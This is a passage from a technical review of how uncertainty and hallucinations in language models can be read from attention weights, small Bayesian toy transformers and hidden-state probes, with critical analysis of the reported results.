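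The direction of this signal also depends on the task. In the Head Entropy experiments, the untrained average of the lookback ratios had an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.38 on mathematics, where a high ratio was associated with wrong answers. One plausible reason is that a model solving a problem in steps has to attend to the results it has already generated.

Attention should be most informative when the answer depends on the prompt, and some evidence supports this. In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a confidence estimator on several kinds of internal vectors. Attention-layer outputs mattered most for reading comprehension and open-book questions, while feed-forward outputs mattered more for factual recall.

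### RAUQ: following attention through an answer

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) began with an observation about how attention changes at an error. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model generated "a falcon". One head in layer 29 had attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, but that attention dropped sharply at "falcon".

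RAUQ turns this into a score in four steps and needs no labelled answers:

1. In each layer of the middle third of the network, it selects the head that gives the preceding token the most attention on average over the answer.
2. It sets the confidence of the first answer token to that token's probability, $c_1 = P(y_1)$.
3. For each later token, it combines the token's probability with the confidence carried over from the token before, weighted by the selected head's attention $a_i$ to that token: $c_i = \lambda P(y_i) + (1-\lambda)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$.
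4. It averages $-\log c_i$ over the answer and takes the highest result from any layer.

The constant $\lambda$ is 0.2 for base models, which have had no instruction training. If the previous confidence is 0.8, the new token's probability is 0.9 and the attention is 0.6, the new confidence is $0.18 + 0.384 = 0.564$. If the attention falls to 0.1, the confidence is only 0.244, even though the token is just as probable. This drop also lowers the next token's confidence, which is 0.297 instead of 0.451 if the probability is 0.9 and the attention is 0.6.

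Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on question answering, summarisation and translation. On four base models, its mean AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities. Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality rises when a system discards its most uncertain answers. Random discarding scores 0 and the best possible choice scores 1. On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ scored 0.413 and perplexity 0.370. RAUQ added less than 1% to the running time, while methods that generate several answers and compare them took at least five times as long as normal generation.

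For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ replaces the token probability with an entropy-based confidence and sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the attention term has little influence. It scored 0.379 on two such models, compared with 0.365 for the average entropy of the output tokens alone. Attention seems to improve on the output probabilities alone, but most of the score comes from the probabilities.

The formula also makes RAUQ sensitive to answer length. Suppose every token has probability 0.9, every attention weight is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A one-token answer gets an uncertainty of 0.11 and a ten-token answer gets 0.99, because the formula uses the full probability only for the first token. Perplexity is the same for both answers. Sensitivity to length may help on some datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, perplexity scored 0.244 with Llama-3.1 8B, while the probability of the whole answer,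 which also falls with every extra token, scored 0.459, close to RAUQ's 0.506. The length effect levels off in long texts, so it is less likely to explain RAUQ's gains in translation.

The level of attention to the preceding token predicts errors better than a sudden drop in it, like the one at "falcon". Vazhentsev and colleagues tried three scores based on drops: subtracting the selected head's recent average from the weight, subtracting its average over all earlier tokens, and dividing by that overall average. On Llama these scored 0.366, 0.361 and 0.289, all below the 0.413 of the original score, which uses the weight itself.

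RAUQ also helps diagnose an older measure, the Attention Score in LLM-Check, a 2024 detection method. The score averages the logarithms of certain attention weights over the prompt and the answer, across all heads in a layer. Its rejection ratio on Llama was only 0.069. Leaving out the prompt raised it to 0.101, and selecting heads as RAUQ does raised it to 0.144. This was still far below the ratio for perplexity, so attention to the preceding token is a weak signal by itself.

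### Errors about the prompt and gaps in knowledge

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) call an error intrinsic when a model contradicts its prompt, which can happen even when the model has good knowledge of the subject, and extrinsic when it invents facts that the prompt doesn't supply. They compared RAUQ, which uses attention to only the preceding token, with versions that average attention over all input tokens or all earlier tokens. They also tried averaging across heads and multiplying attention matrices across layers, which estimates how information flows through the whole network.

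On extrinsic errors the best method was semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It did poorly on intrinsic errors. For passages that contradict themselves, the results with Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, preceding token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, average over input tokens | 0.722 |
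| RAUQ, average over all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Semantic entropy fails here because a model can misread a contradictory passage the same way every time. Hajji and colleagues take the success of the broader averages as evidence that attention to the context reveals this kind of uncertainty.

There may be another explanation. Attention weights sum to one, so their average over all $n$ earlier positions is about $1/n$, whatever the pattern. With a 500-token prompt, this average is about 0.002, so the attention term in RAUQ's formula is negligible and each token after the first has a confidence of about $\lambda P(y_i)$. If the first token keeps its full probability, as in the original RAUQ, the score is roughly the perplexity measure plus a penalty for answer length. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and every probability equal to 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.11 and a ten-token answer scores 1.55.

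The average over input tokens is nearly as small, which is also how Hajji and colleagues explain why the two versions score the same. Much of the gain over perplexity may therefore come from answer length. They also chose $\lambda$ to maximise AUROC on the benchmarks they used for evaluation, which favours their methods over methods with nothing to tune.

The overall comparison pools questions from all datasets before computing AUROC, so a score can do better by telling the datasets apart, which is the same problem as recognising a question's topic. With Mistral-7B, for example, uncertainty was high for questions about invented entities and low for answerable reading questions. Unanswerable reading questions fell in between, and the signal separated them much less clearly from the answerable ones.

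### A trained network that reads attention

Shelmanov and colleagues take the opposite approach to RAUQ by using a second network to find the useful attention patterns. Their detector, UHead, is a transformer with about 10 million parameters that leaves the language model unchanged. For each token of a response, it receives the attention weights on the last few tokens from every head in every layer, along with the highest output probabilities. It uses these to estimate whether each factual claim in the response is false.

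Mistral 7B wrote biographies of well-known people for the training data, and GPT-4o split the text into claims and labelled them. The performance metric was PR-AUC, which averages the share of flagged claims that are false over all thresholds. A random detector's score equals the proportion of false claims in the dataset, so the same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

| Topic | Random | Lookback Lens | UHead |
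|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

UHead transferred well to other topics, although all the prompts asked for factual descriptions of famous things. In a separate test with Gemma 2 9B, a version trained only on English biographies also worked on Russian, Chinese and German ones.

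On biographies held out for tuning, UHead scored 0.642 with attention weights and probabilities as inputs, but 0.582 with hidden states alone. With all three inputs together, it scored 0.589. Adding hidden states can't have removed information, so the likely cause of the drop is overfitting. Versions with hidden states did begin to overfit after one to three passes through the data. Probes on hidden states often fail on new data for related reasons.

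Shelmanov and colleagues also correlated each head's attention to the preceding token with whether the current token belonged to a false claim. The correlation was near zero for most heads and moderately positive or negative for a few. Attention to the preceding token therefore falls at errors in some heads, as RAUQ assumes, but rises in others. UHead can learn both patterns because it is trained with labels.

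### Predicting errors and representing confidence

An error detector can work well without measuring the model's confidence. The topic detector in the film example ranks answers well even if the model is equally confident in all of them. UHead, a transformer with 10 million parameters, might also combine many weak clues into an estimate that the language model itself never computes.

Even a perfect measure of confidence would miss some errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers RAUQ rated least uncertain were common misconceptions. If a model has learned a misconception from its training data, it may be confident in it for the same reasons it is confident in true statements. A score that rates such answers as certain may therefore reflect the model's confidence accurately, even though the answers are wrong.

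Van Dijk suggests that attention is diffuse when a model lacks knowledge, but tightly focused on misleading tokens when it is confidently wrong. If so, errors would occur at both high and low attention entropy, with correct answers in between, and neither a high nor a low score alone would identify every error.

These detectors also read the attention weights from outside the network, whereas later layers receive only the averaged values. The experiments therefore don't establish that the model has access to the signal or uses it. Results from editing the weights would be hard to interpret, because flattening a head's attention raises its entropy but also changes what the head retrieves. A more hesitant answer could come from worse information rather than from the higher entropy.

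## Small transformers whose correct uncertainty is known

Nobody can calculate how uncertain a language model should be about a trivia question, so researchers can judge an error detector only by answers marked right or wrong. In artificial tasks, researchers write the rules that generate the data, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every possible next token and compare a small transformer's output with it at every position. They can also test whether the hidden states encode the exact distribution over whatever the prompt leaves open.

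### Why training favours the correct distribution

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and each training sequence records several flips of one coin from the bag. After one head, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a two-headed coin at 2/3, because such a coin was twice as likely to land heads. The chance of another head is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. This is the posterior predictive probability, which averages the predictions under each possibility and weights them by the posterior. For a context $c$, a query $x$ and an unknown $\theta$ (here, the type of coin),

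$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c)$$

A network's average loss is lowest when its output $q$ equals this distribution. The loss on each training case is $-\log q(y \mid x, c)$. Across all cases with the same context and query, the answer $y$ turns up with probability $p(y \mid x, c)$, so the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p \log q = -\sum_y p \log p + \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

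The first term on the right is the entropy of the correct distribution, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. For the coin, an output of 5/6 costs 0.65 bits per flip on average, an output of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and an overconfident output of 0.99 costs 1.12 bits. (A bit is the unit of entropy with base-2 logarithms and equals 0.69 nats.)

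In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) state this as a theorem and point out that it holds for any architecture, so it can't show that a particular network reaches the optimum. There may be no weights with which the network computes the posterior, or gradient descent may stop at worse ones. Contexts that never occur in training don't affect the loss, so the theorem doesn't constrain the output for those contexts. It also doesn't constrain the hidden states.

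### Belief states in the residual stream

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates tokens from a state that an observer never sees. At each step the state may change, and the new state determines the probabilities of the next token. To predict well, an observer needs the belief state, which is the posterior distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on an HMM called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state emits its own typical token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability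 of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $x$, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator rescales the three numbers to sum to one.

| Tokens so far | Belief in the states typical of A, B, C | Entropy of the belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.58 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.76 |
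| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 1.20 |

Each belief consists of three numbers that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. The next token shrinks that copy again, and the nested copies form a fractal.

The transformer had four layers with one attention head each and hidden states of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token, then ran every possible sequence through it. They used ordinary linear regression to predict the correct belief $b$ from the final hidden state $h$, fitting a matrix $W$ and offset $w_0$ so that $b \approx Wh + w_0$. The predicted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

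A regression with 64 inputs might fit the expected shape to data that doesn't contain it, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the model's predictions improved.

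In Mess3, however, the three output probabilities of any model that predicts well already determine the belief exactly. The probability that the next token is A equals $\tfrac13 + 0.66\,(b_A - \tfrac13)$, where $b_A$ is the belief in the state typical of A. The new finding is that a linear map can recover the belief from the hidden state, before the softmax.

In a second process, called RRXOR, different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Just before either random bit, an observer who has worked out where each three-bit cycle starts gives the next token even odds. The observer's beliefs at those two points still differ, because the next token becomes certain only after the second random bit. Next-token training can reward a model for distinguishing such beliefs, since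 the difference affects later predictions.

The RRXOR transformer did keep them apart. Shai and colleagues decoded beliefs from its hidden states, and the distances between these beliefs matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95. For distances between next-token distributions, the $R^2$ was 0.31. They found this structure only when they joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector, and the final layer had lost much of it. Joining layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, so this result needs held-out tests even more than the Mess3 result.

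Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief linearly, so the linearity of the map is an empirical finding rather than a requirement of the task.

A linear probe for uncertainty could fail on a hidden state even when another linear probe can read the full posterior from it perfectly, because no linear function of the belief alone gives its entropy. Entropy is zero at all three corners of the triangle and highest in the middle, but a linear function that is zero at the corners is zero everywhere.

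### How attention builds a belief

The formula for the belief is recursive, since each update starts from the previous belief, but attention reads all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer handles this on Mess3. The value vectors form three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle. The attention weights depend almost entirely on distance. In a version of Mess3 that keeps its state with probability 0.7, the weight is multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back, which is also the rate at which evidence about an old state goes out of date.

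The head therefore adds up the evidence from each token, giving older tokens less weight. This sum isn't yet the correct belief, because under Bayes' rule the tokens' contributions aren't independent. The feed-forward network then transforms the sum into the correct belief.

In this model, attention entropy carries almost no information about uncertainty. In the same version of Mess3, where each state emits its typical token with probability 0.6, the belief has an entropy of 1.10 bits after A, A and 1.45 bits after A, B. The head assigns nearly the same weights in both cases, and the difference between the two beliefs comes from the value vectors.

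Shai and colleagues said they hadn't tested whether their model uses the belief. Later studies have tested this by editing beliefs inside small transformers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced the part of a hidden state that represents a belief with the corresponding part from a different sequence, and next-token probabilities shifted towards those Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) added fixed amounts along the direction that represents a belief about a hidden cause. The predictions for several effects of that cause moved together, in about the proportions Bayes' rule requires.

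Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the direction the model uses, though. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returned to the Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues, where one can calculate the correct output for any edited belief and compare it with the model's. It mainly found that probes fitted without a penalty on large coefficients (regularisation) favour directions that fail this test. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also treats decoding a belief and using it to change the output as separate tests.

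### Crossing out possibilities in a 20-symbol task

Agarwal and colleagues call their controlled, artificial tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". The simplest task uses a random bijection, a one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The model receives input-output pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. Because each output belongs to only one input, every pair rules out one output for later inputs. At step $k$ the model has received $k-1$ pairs, so $21-k$ outputs remain, all equally likely, and the correct entropy is $\log_2(21-k)$ bits.

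| Step | Outputs still possible | Correct entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 13 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 17 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.00 |

The first pair removes only 0.07 bits of uncertainty, while the eighteenth removes 0.58. (The paper describes the entropy as falling by one bit per pair, which contradicts its own formula.)

There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings, and every sequence uses a new one, so a model can't memorise the answers. Agarwal and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters and tested it on 2,000 new pairings. On average, the entropy of its output differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits.

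A model can have the correct entropy but the wrong distribution. At step 17, for example, a model that spread its probability evenly over four outputs already ruled out would also have an entropy of 2 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions and found an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats. They also report an average total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place, of 0.027. Under the usual definition, a distance that large would imply a divergence of at least 0.0015 nats, so the two figures aren't quite consistent, but both indicate a small error.

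### Tracking a state that changes

In the second wind tunnel, every sequence comes from a new random HMM with five hidden states and five symbols. A header describes the HMM's probabilities, and the model has to apply them to the observations that follow. Agarwal and colleagues trained a nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters on sequences of 20 observations, and its average entropy error at that length was 0.000075 bits. Renumbering the hidden states made almost no difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model predicts the hidden state or the next observation. If it predicts the hidden state, it was trained directly to output the posterior, unlike the models in Shai and colleagues' experiments.

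The error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 observations and to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50, 2.5 times the training length of 20. Agarwal and colleagues see no jump at step 20 and take this as strong evidence that the model learned a general updating rule.

These averages understate the error on the new steps, because a transformer's output at step 10 doesn't depend on how long the sequence becomes. If the averages cover every step, the error was about 0.037 bits over steps 21 to 30 and 0.053 bits over steps 31 to 50. Most of the increase therefore came soon after the training length. Even 0.053 bits is small compared with the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits for five symbols.

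Attention in the later layers matters for this generalisation. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50.

A third task, regression, tests uncertainty about a continuous quantity. The model receives six noisy examples of a linear function of three variables and must predict the output for a seventh input. The correct prediction is a bell curve whose width depends on where the new input lies relative to the others, so the model must recover the kind of variance that a single attention head leaves out. The model's average divergence from the correct curve was 0.034 nats, about the same as for a curve with the right centre and a standard deviation a fifth too large. A plain feed-forward network of the same size averaged 0.22 nats.

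Agarwal and colleagues also compared four architectures on the first two tasks. An LSTM is an older recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer one whose updates depend more flexibly on the input. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence as one long input.

| Network | Error on bijections (bits) | Error on HMMs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
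| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The MLP failed on both tasks even though its input contained all the evidence. But attention isn't necessary for correct uncertainty, since the LSTM did nearly as well as the transformer on bijections and Mamba did better on HMMs.

The transformer's HMM error in this comparison is about 650 times the headline figure of 0.000075 bits, although the two models are almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they had optimised the headline model for the task. The headline figure is therefore a best case that not every transformer of that size would reach.

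Mamba also shows why a linear probe can miss uncertainty. Its output entropy was off by only 0.024 bits, but a linear probe on its final layer explained just 40% of the variance in the correct entropy. Its hidden states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state of the HMM. Certainty about any one HMM state gives low entropy, and a linear function can't easily assign the same low value to all five clusters.

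### When training misses the optimum

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports tasks on which small transformers do not reach the theorem's optimum. Half of the sequences used arbitrary pairings of the numbers 0 to 15, and half used rotations, which add a fixed shift to every input and wrap around after 15. After three pairs that fit a single shift, the probability of a rotation is 99.5%, and the correct entropy for the next output is 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits if rotations were impossible.

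With ordinary numbers as tokens, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy on average, and a model with 152 million parameters came within 0.005 bits. For the first 80,000 training steps, the smaller model only ruled out outputs that had already been used. It then suddenly learned to recognise rotations.

Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed which symbol stood for which number in every sequence, and put a key at the start of each one. The correct entropy is unchanged, because the key is enough to translate the symbols back into numbers. But the error was 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits in a model with 316 million parameters. These models learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared but not to recognise rotations, so they remained very uncertain where they should have been almost sure.

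The difficulty was combining two skills. A transformer trained only to read the key did so with 100% accuracy, but one that also had to add the shift reached only 18.6%. When the symbols were arbitrary but had the same meanings in every sequence, the error on the original task fell to 0.009 bits. Reassigning the symbols also did no harm when the pattern required no arithmetic. The error was again 0.009 bits in one such task, where the pairings were symmetric (if 3 went to 9, then 9 went to 3).

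### Attention settles while its output keeps improving

Agarwal and colleagues compared the bijection wind-tunnel model after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. Its attention maps barely changed, but its calibration improved, mainly late in each sequence, when few possible outputs remain.

Over the same period, the vectors that attention produces for low-entropy positions spread out. At 100,000 steps, they were nearly identical. By 150,000 steps, they lay along a smooth curve in order of posterior entropy. The correct entropy is 2 bits with four outputs left, 1.58 with three and 1 with two. If attention produces nearly the same vector in all three cases, the later layers have little information to distinguish them. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "frame-precision dissociation" to describe calibration improving while attention stays stable.

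Their companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), offers an explanation based on the gradients of a single head. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$, and let $b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$$

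The first gradient changes the attention scores and depends on how the values compare with one another. If a head splits its attention equally between two positions with $b = 0.3$ each, both scores have a gradient of zero. Each value vector still has a gradient of $0.5u_i$ from position $i$, so while the output has an error, the values can keep improving even after the attention scores stop changing.

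The derivation covers one head in one layer, without a residual stream or normalisation, so it makes the observed pattern plausible but doesn't prove that it must occur in a full transformer.

For the wind-tunnel models, the companion paper reports that a single direction accounts for 84% to 90% of the variation in the value representations and correlates above 0.9 with posterior entropy. In the bijection task, however, the correct entropy depends only on the step number as long as inputs don't repeat. A curve ordered by entropy is therefore also ordered by position, and the model could produce it by counting pairs. Counting alone can't explain the accurate probabilities, because the model must also track which outputs remain. HMMs would provide a cleaner test of the curve, since their posterior entropy rises and falls with the observations.

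In the first layer of the bijection model, queries have some similarity to many keys. By the last layer, the similarity is concentrated on a few keys, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. If this is right, attention in the deep layers carries some information about what remains uncertain.

This sharpening happens from layer to layer, however, and doesn't imply that attention entropy follows posterior entropy from step to step. The earlier pairs contain only outputs already ruled out, so a head can't find the remaining ones there. A head might instead attend equally to every used output to rule them all out. At step 5 it would attend to four positions and have an attention entropy of 2 bits, while the posterior entropy is 4 bits. At step 17 it would attend to 16 positions and have an attention entropy of 4 bits, while the posterior entropy is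 2 bits. Uncertainty could be calculated exactly from this head's attention entropy, which would rise as uncertainty fell.

### From wind tunnels to language models

The wind-tunnel models have 2 to 3 million parameters and solve one narrow task each. The experiments test only uncertainty about variables in the context, such as the pairing or the hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about uncertainty over the network's weights. A model can match the posterior perfectly without representing gaps in its own training, such as a fact it never learned.

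Evidence from larger models is noisier. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the same team gave language models prompts with up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. They compared each model's predictive entropy with the result of a simple Bayesian calculation. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

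Those errors are large for a choice between two labels. Under the paper's assumptions, the next label after eight identical ones has an 81% chance of matching them. Its entropy is then 0.70 bits, the lowest correct value possible with eight examples. If error is measured against the entropy of the next label, a model that always gave even odds would be off by at most 0.30 bits, which is less than the average error of four of the five models.

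Dalal and colleagues also found large errors when they gave the symmetric-pairing task to five commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They had to estimate the entropies from the five most probable tokens or from 20 sampled answers, and the errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. A smaller entropy error doesn't guarantee more accurate beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error, but its implied probability that the pairing was symmetric was off by 0.50 on average. GPT-4o's entropy error was slightly larger, at 0.60 bits, but its implied probability was off by only 0.18.

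In the larger models, Agarwal and colleagues looked for a direction in the last layer's value vectors that tracks predictive entropy. The absolute correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across three models on varied prompts, and from 0.14 to 0.51 on mathematics prompts. How much attention sharpened depended heavily on the architecture. Attention entropy fell by 86% from the first layer to the last in Phi-2, but by only 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. Attention sinks also lower attention entropy, so even the larger drop needn't mean that the model is eliminating hypotheses.

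Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M, a small language model, relies on the entropy direction. Removing the direction from five layers at once reduced its correlation with predictive entropy from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's calibration on the word-labelling task changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's inference but does not carry it out.

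## Reading uncertainty from the hidden states of language models

In the artificial tasks, researchers could fit a linear map from a hidden state to the exact posterior. A probe of a language model has to be trained on a substitute, such as whether the model's answer was correct, and probes trained on different substitutes give different scores for the same hidden state.

### How researchers build a probe

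Most probes are logistic regressions. For a hidden state $h$ and a label $z$ that is 0 or 1, the probe computes

$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The probe learns the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Building one takes six steps:

1. Choose a token. At the last token of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet. At the last token of the answer, the hidden state can also reflect what the model wrote.
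2. Choose a layer, usually by training a probe on each of several layers and keeping the one that does best on validation data.
3. Label each example.
4. Choose a loss. The two common ones are the negative log of the probability given to the correct label and the Brier loss, $(P - z)^2$.
5. Test the probe on examples that played no part in the fitting or in the choice of layer.
6. If necessary, recalibrate the scores on more held-out data. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies.

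The Brier loss, like the logarithmic loss, is lowest on average when the probe's output equals the true frequency of label 1. If 70% of the examples with a certain hidden state have label 1, the average Brier loss is 0.21 for an output of 0.7 and 0.27 for an output of 0.95.

The held-out test matters because hidden states are large. Each one in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. With 1,000 training examples, a linear probe has more coefficients than examples, so it can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

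### The label decides what the probe measures

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten sampled answers. A correctness label marks the answer as wrong, but a label based on disagreement among the samples marks the model as certain. Two probes, each trained on one of these labels, could therefore give the same hidden state opposite scores and both be accurate.

| Label | What the probe estimates | What the label misses |
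|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | The chance of an error | Whether the model was unsure or confidently wrong |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | How much the model's answers vary | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| A larger model's confidence | Whether a better model could predict the next token | Facts that neither model has learned |

Researchers also need an answer key to produce correctness labels, but they can produce the other two kinds for any text from model outputs alone.

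### Semantic entropy from one hidden state

Semantic entropy, the sampling method that did poorly on self-contradictory passages, dates from 2023. It samples $N$ answers and uses a second model to check which of them imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Answers that imply each other form a cluster, and the score is the entropy of the cluster sizes $n_k$:

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \log \frac{n_k}{N}$$

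The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats if six of ten answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, and zero if all ten name Sydney.

The drawback of semantic entropy is the compute needed to sample five to ten answers for every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state instead. They still sampled ten answers per question to make the training labels, but the trained probe needs only one pass through the model.

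Kossen and colleagues labelled each semantic entropy "high" or "low". They chose the threshold that minimised the total squared distance between each entropy and the mean of its group. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.6. They then trained logistic regressions to predict the label from hidden states at the end of the question and at the end of a single answer.

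The probes could predict semantic entropy in models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, even from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They detected wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness, but not as well as the sampling they replaced. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to find in the hidden state because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

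A semantic entropy probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is above a threshold, which isn't the probability that the answer is wrong. The threshold also depends on the dataset, so an entropy of 0.9 could count as high in a set of easy questions and low in a set of hard ones. The labels are noisy too. If a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will match it only 35% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would therefore need a second fitted function to convert its output into a probability of being correct.

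### Predicting where a larger model is confident

Semantic entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model's answers to "Name a city in Australia" will vary even if it has learned every city in the country. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for individual tokens of ordinary text.

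After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next token is almost fixed, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so a model can be unsure without lacking knowledge (aleatoric uncertainty). "Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" labels such cases automatically by using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model is unsure of the next token but the large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are unsure, it counts as aleatoric.

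Small and large models tend to be unsure at the same tokens, so a probe could do well just by reading the small model's predictive entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues built their dataset to prevent this:

1. They ran both models on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model couldn't have memorised them.
2. They kept only tokens where the small model's predictive entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is like a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
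3. Among these, they kept tokens where the large model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's.
4. They balanced the two classes for each preceding token, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning, for instance, that many continuations are possible after a full stop.

They then used Wikipedia to train linear probes on a middle layer of the small model. The table gives the probes' AUROC for detecting where the large model is confident.

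| Test | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia, small model's entropy only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The hidden state evidently contains information about the larger model's confidence that the small model's own entropy lacks. A probe on the preceding token's embedding scored only 0.54, so that token doesn't explain the result either. Ahdritz and colleagues also retrained the small model's output layer to imitate the large model and used the entropy of the new output, but this raised the LLaMA scores to only 0.63 and 0.66.

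Middle layers worked better than the last one. With labels from the 65B model, the middle layer scored 0.93 on Wikipedia and 0.81 on the parliamentary text, while the last layer scored 0.88 and 0.69. In Pythia, however, even the first layer gave useful predictions, so part of the signal may come from shallow features of the text.

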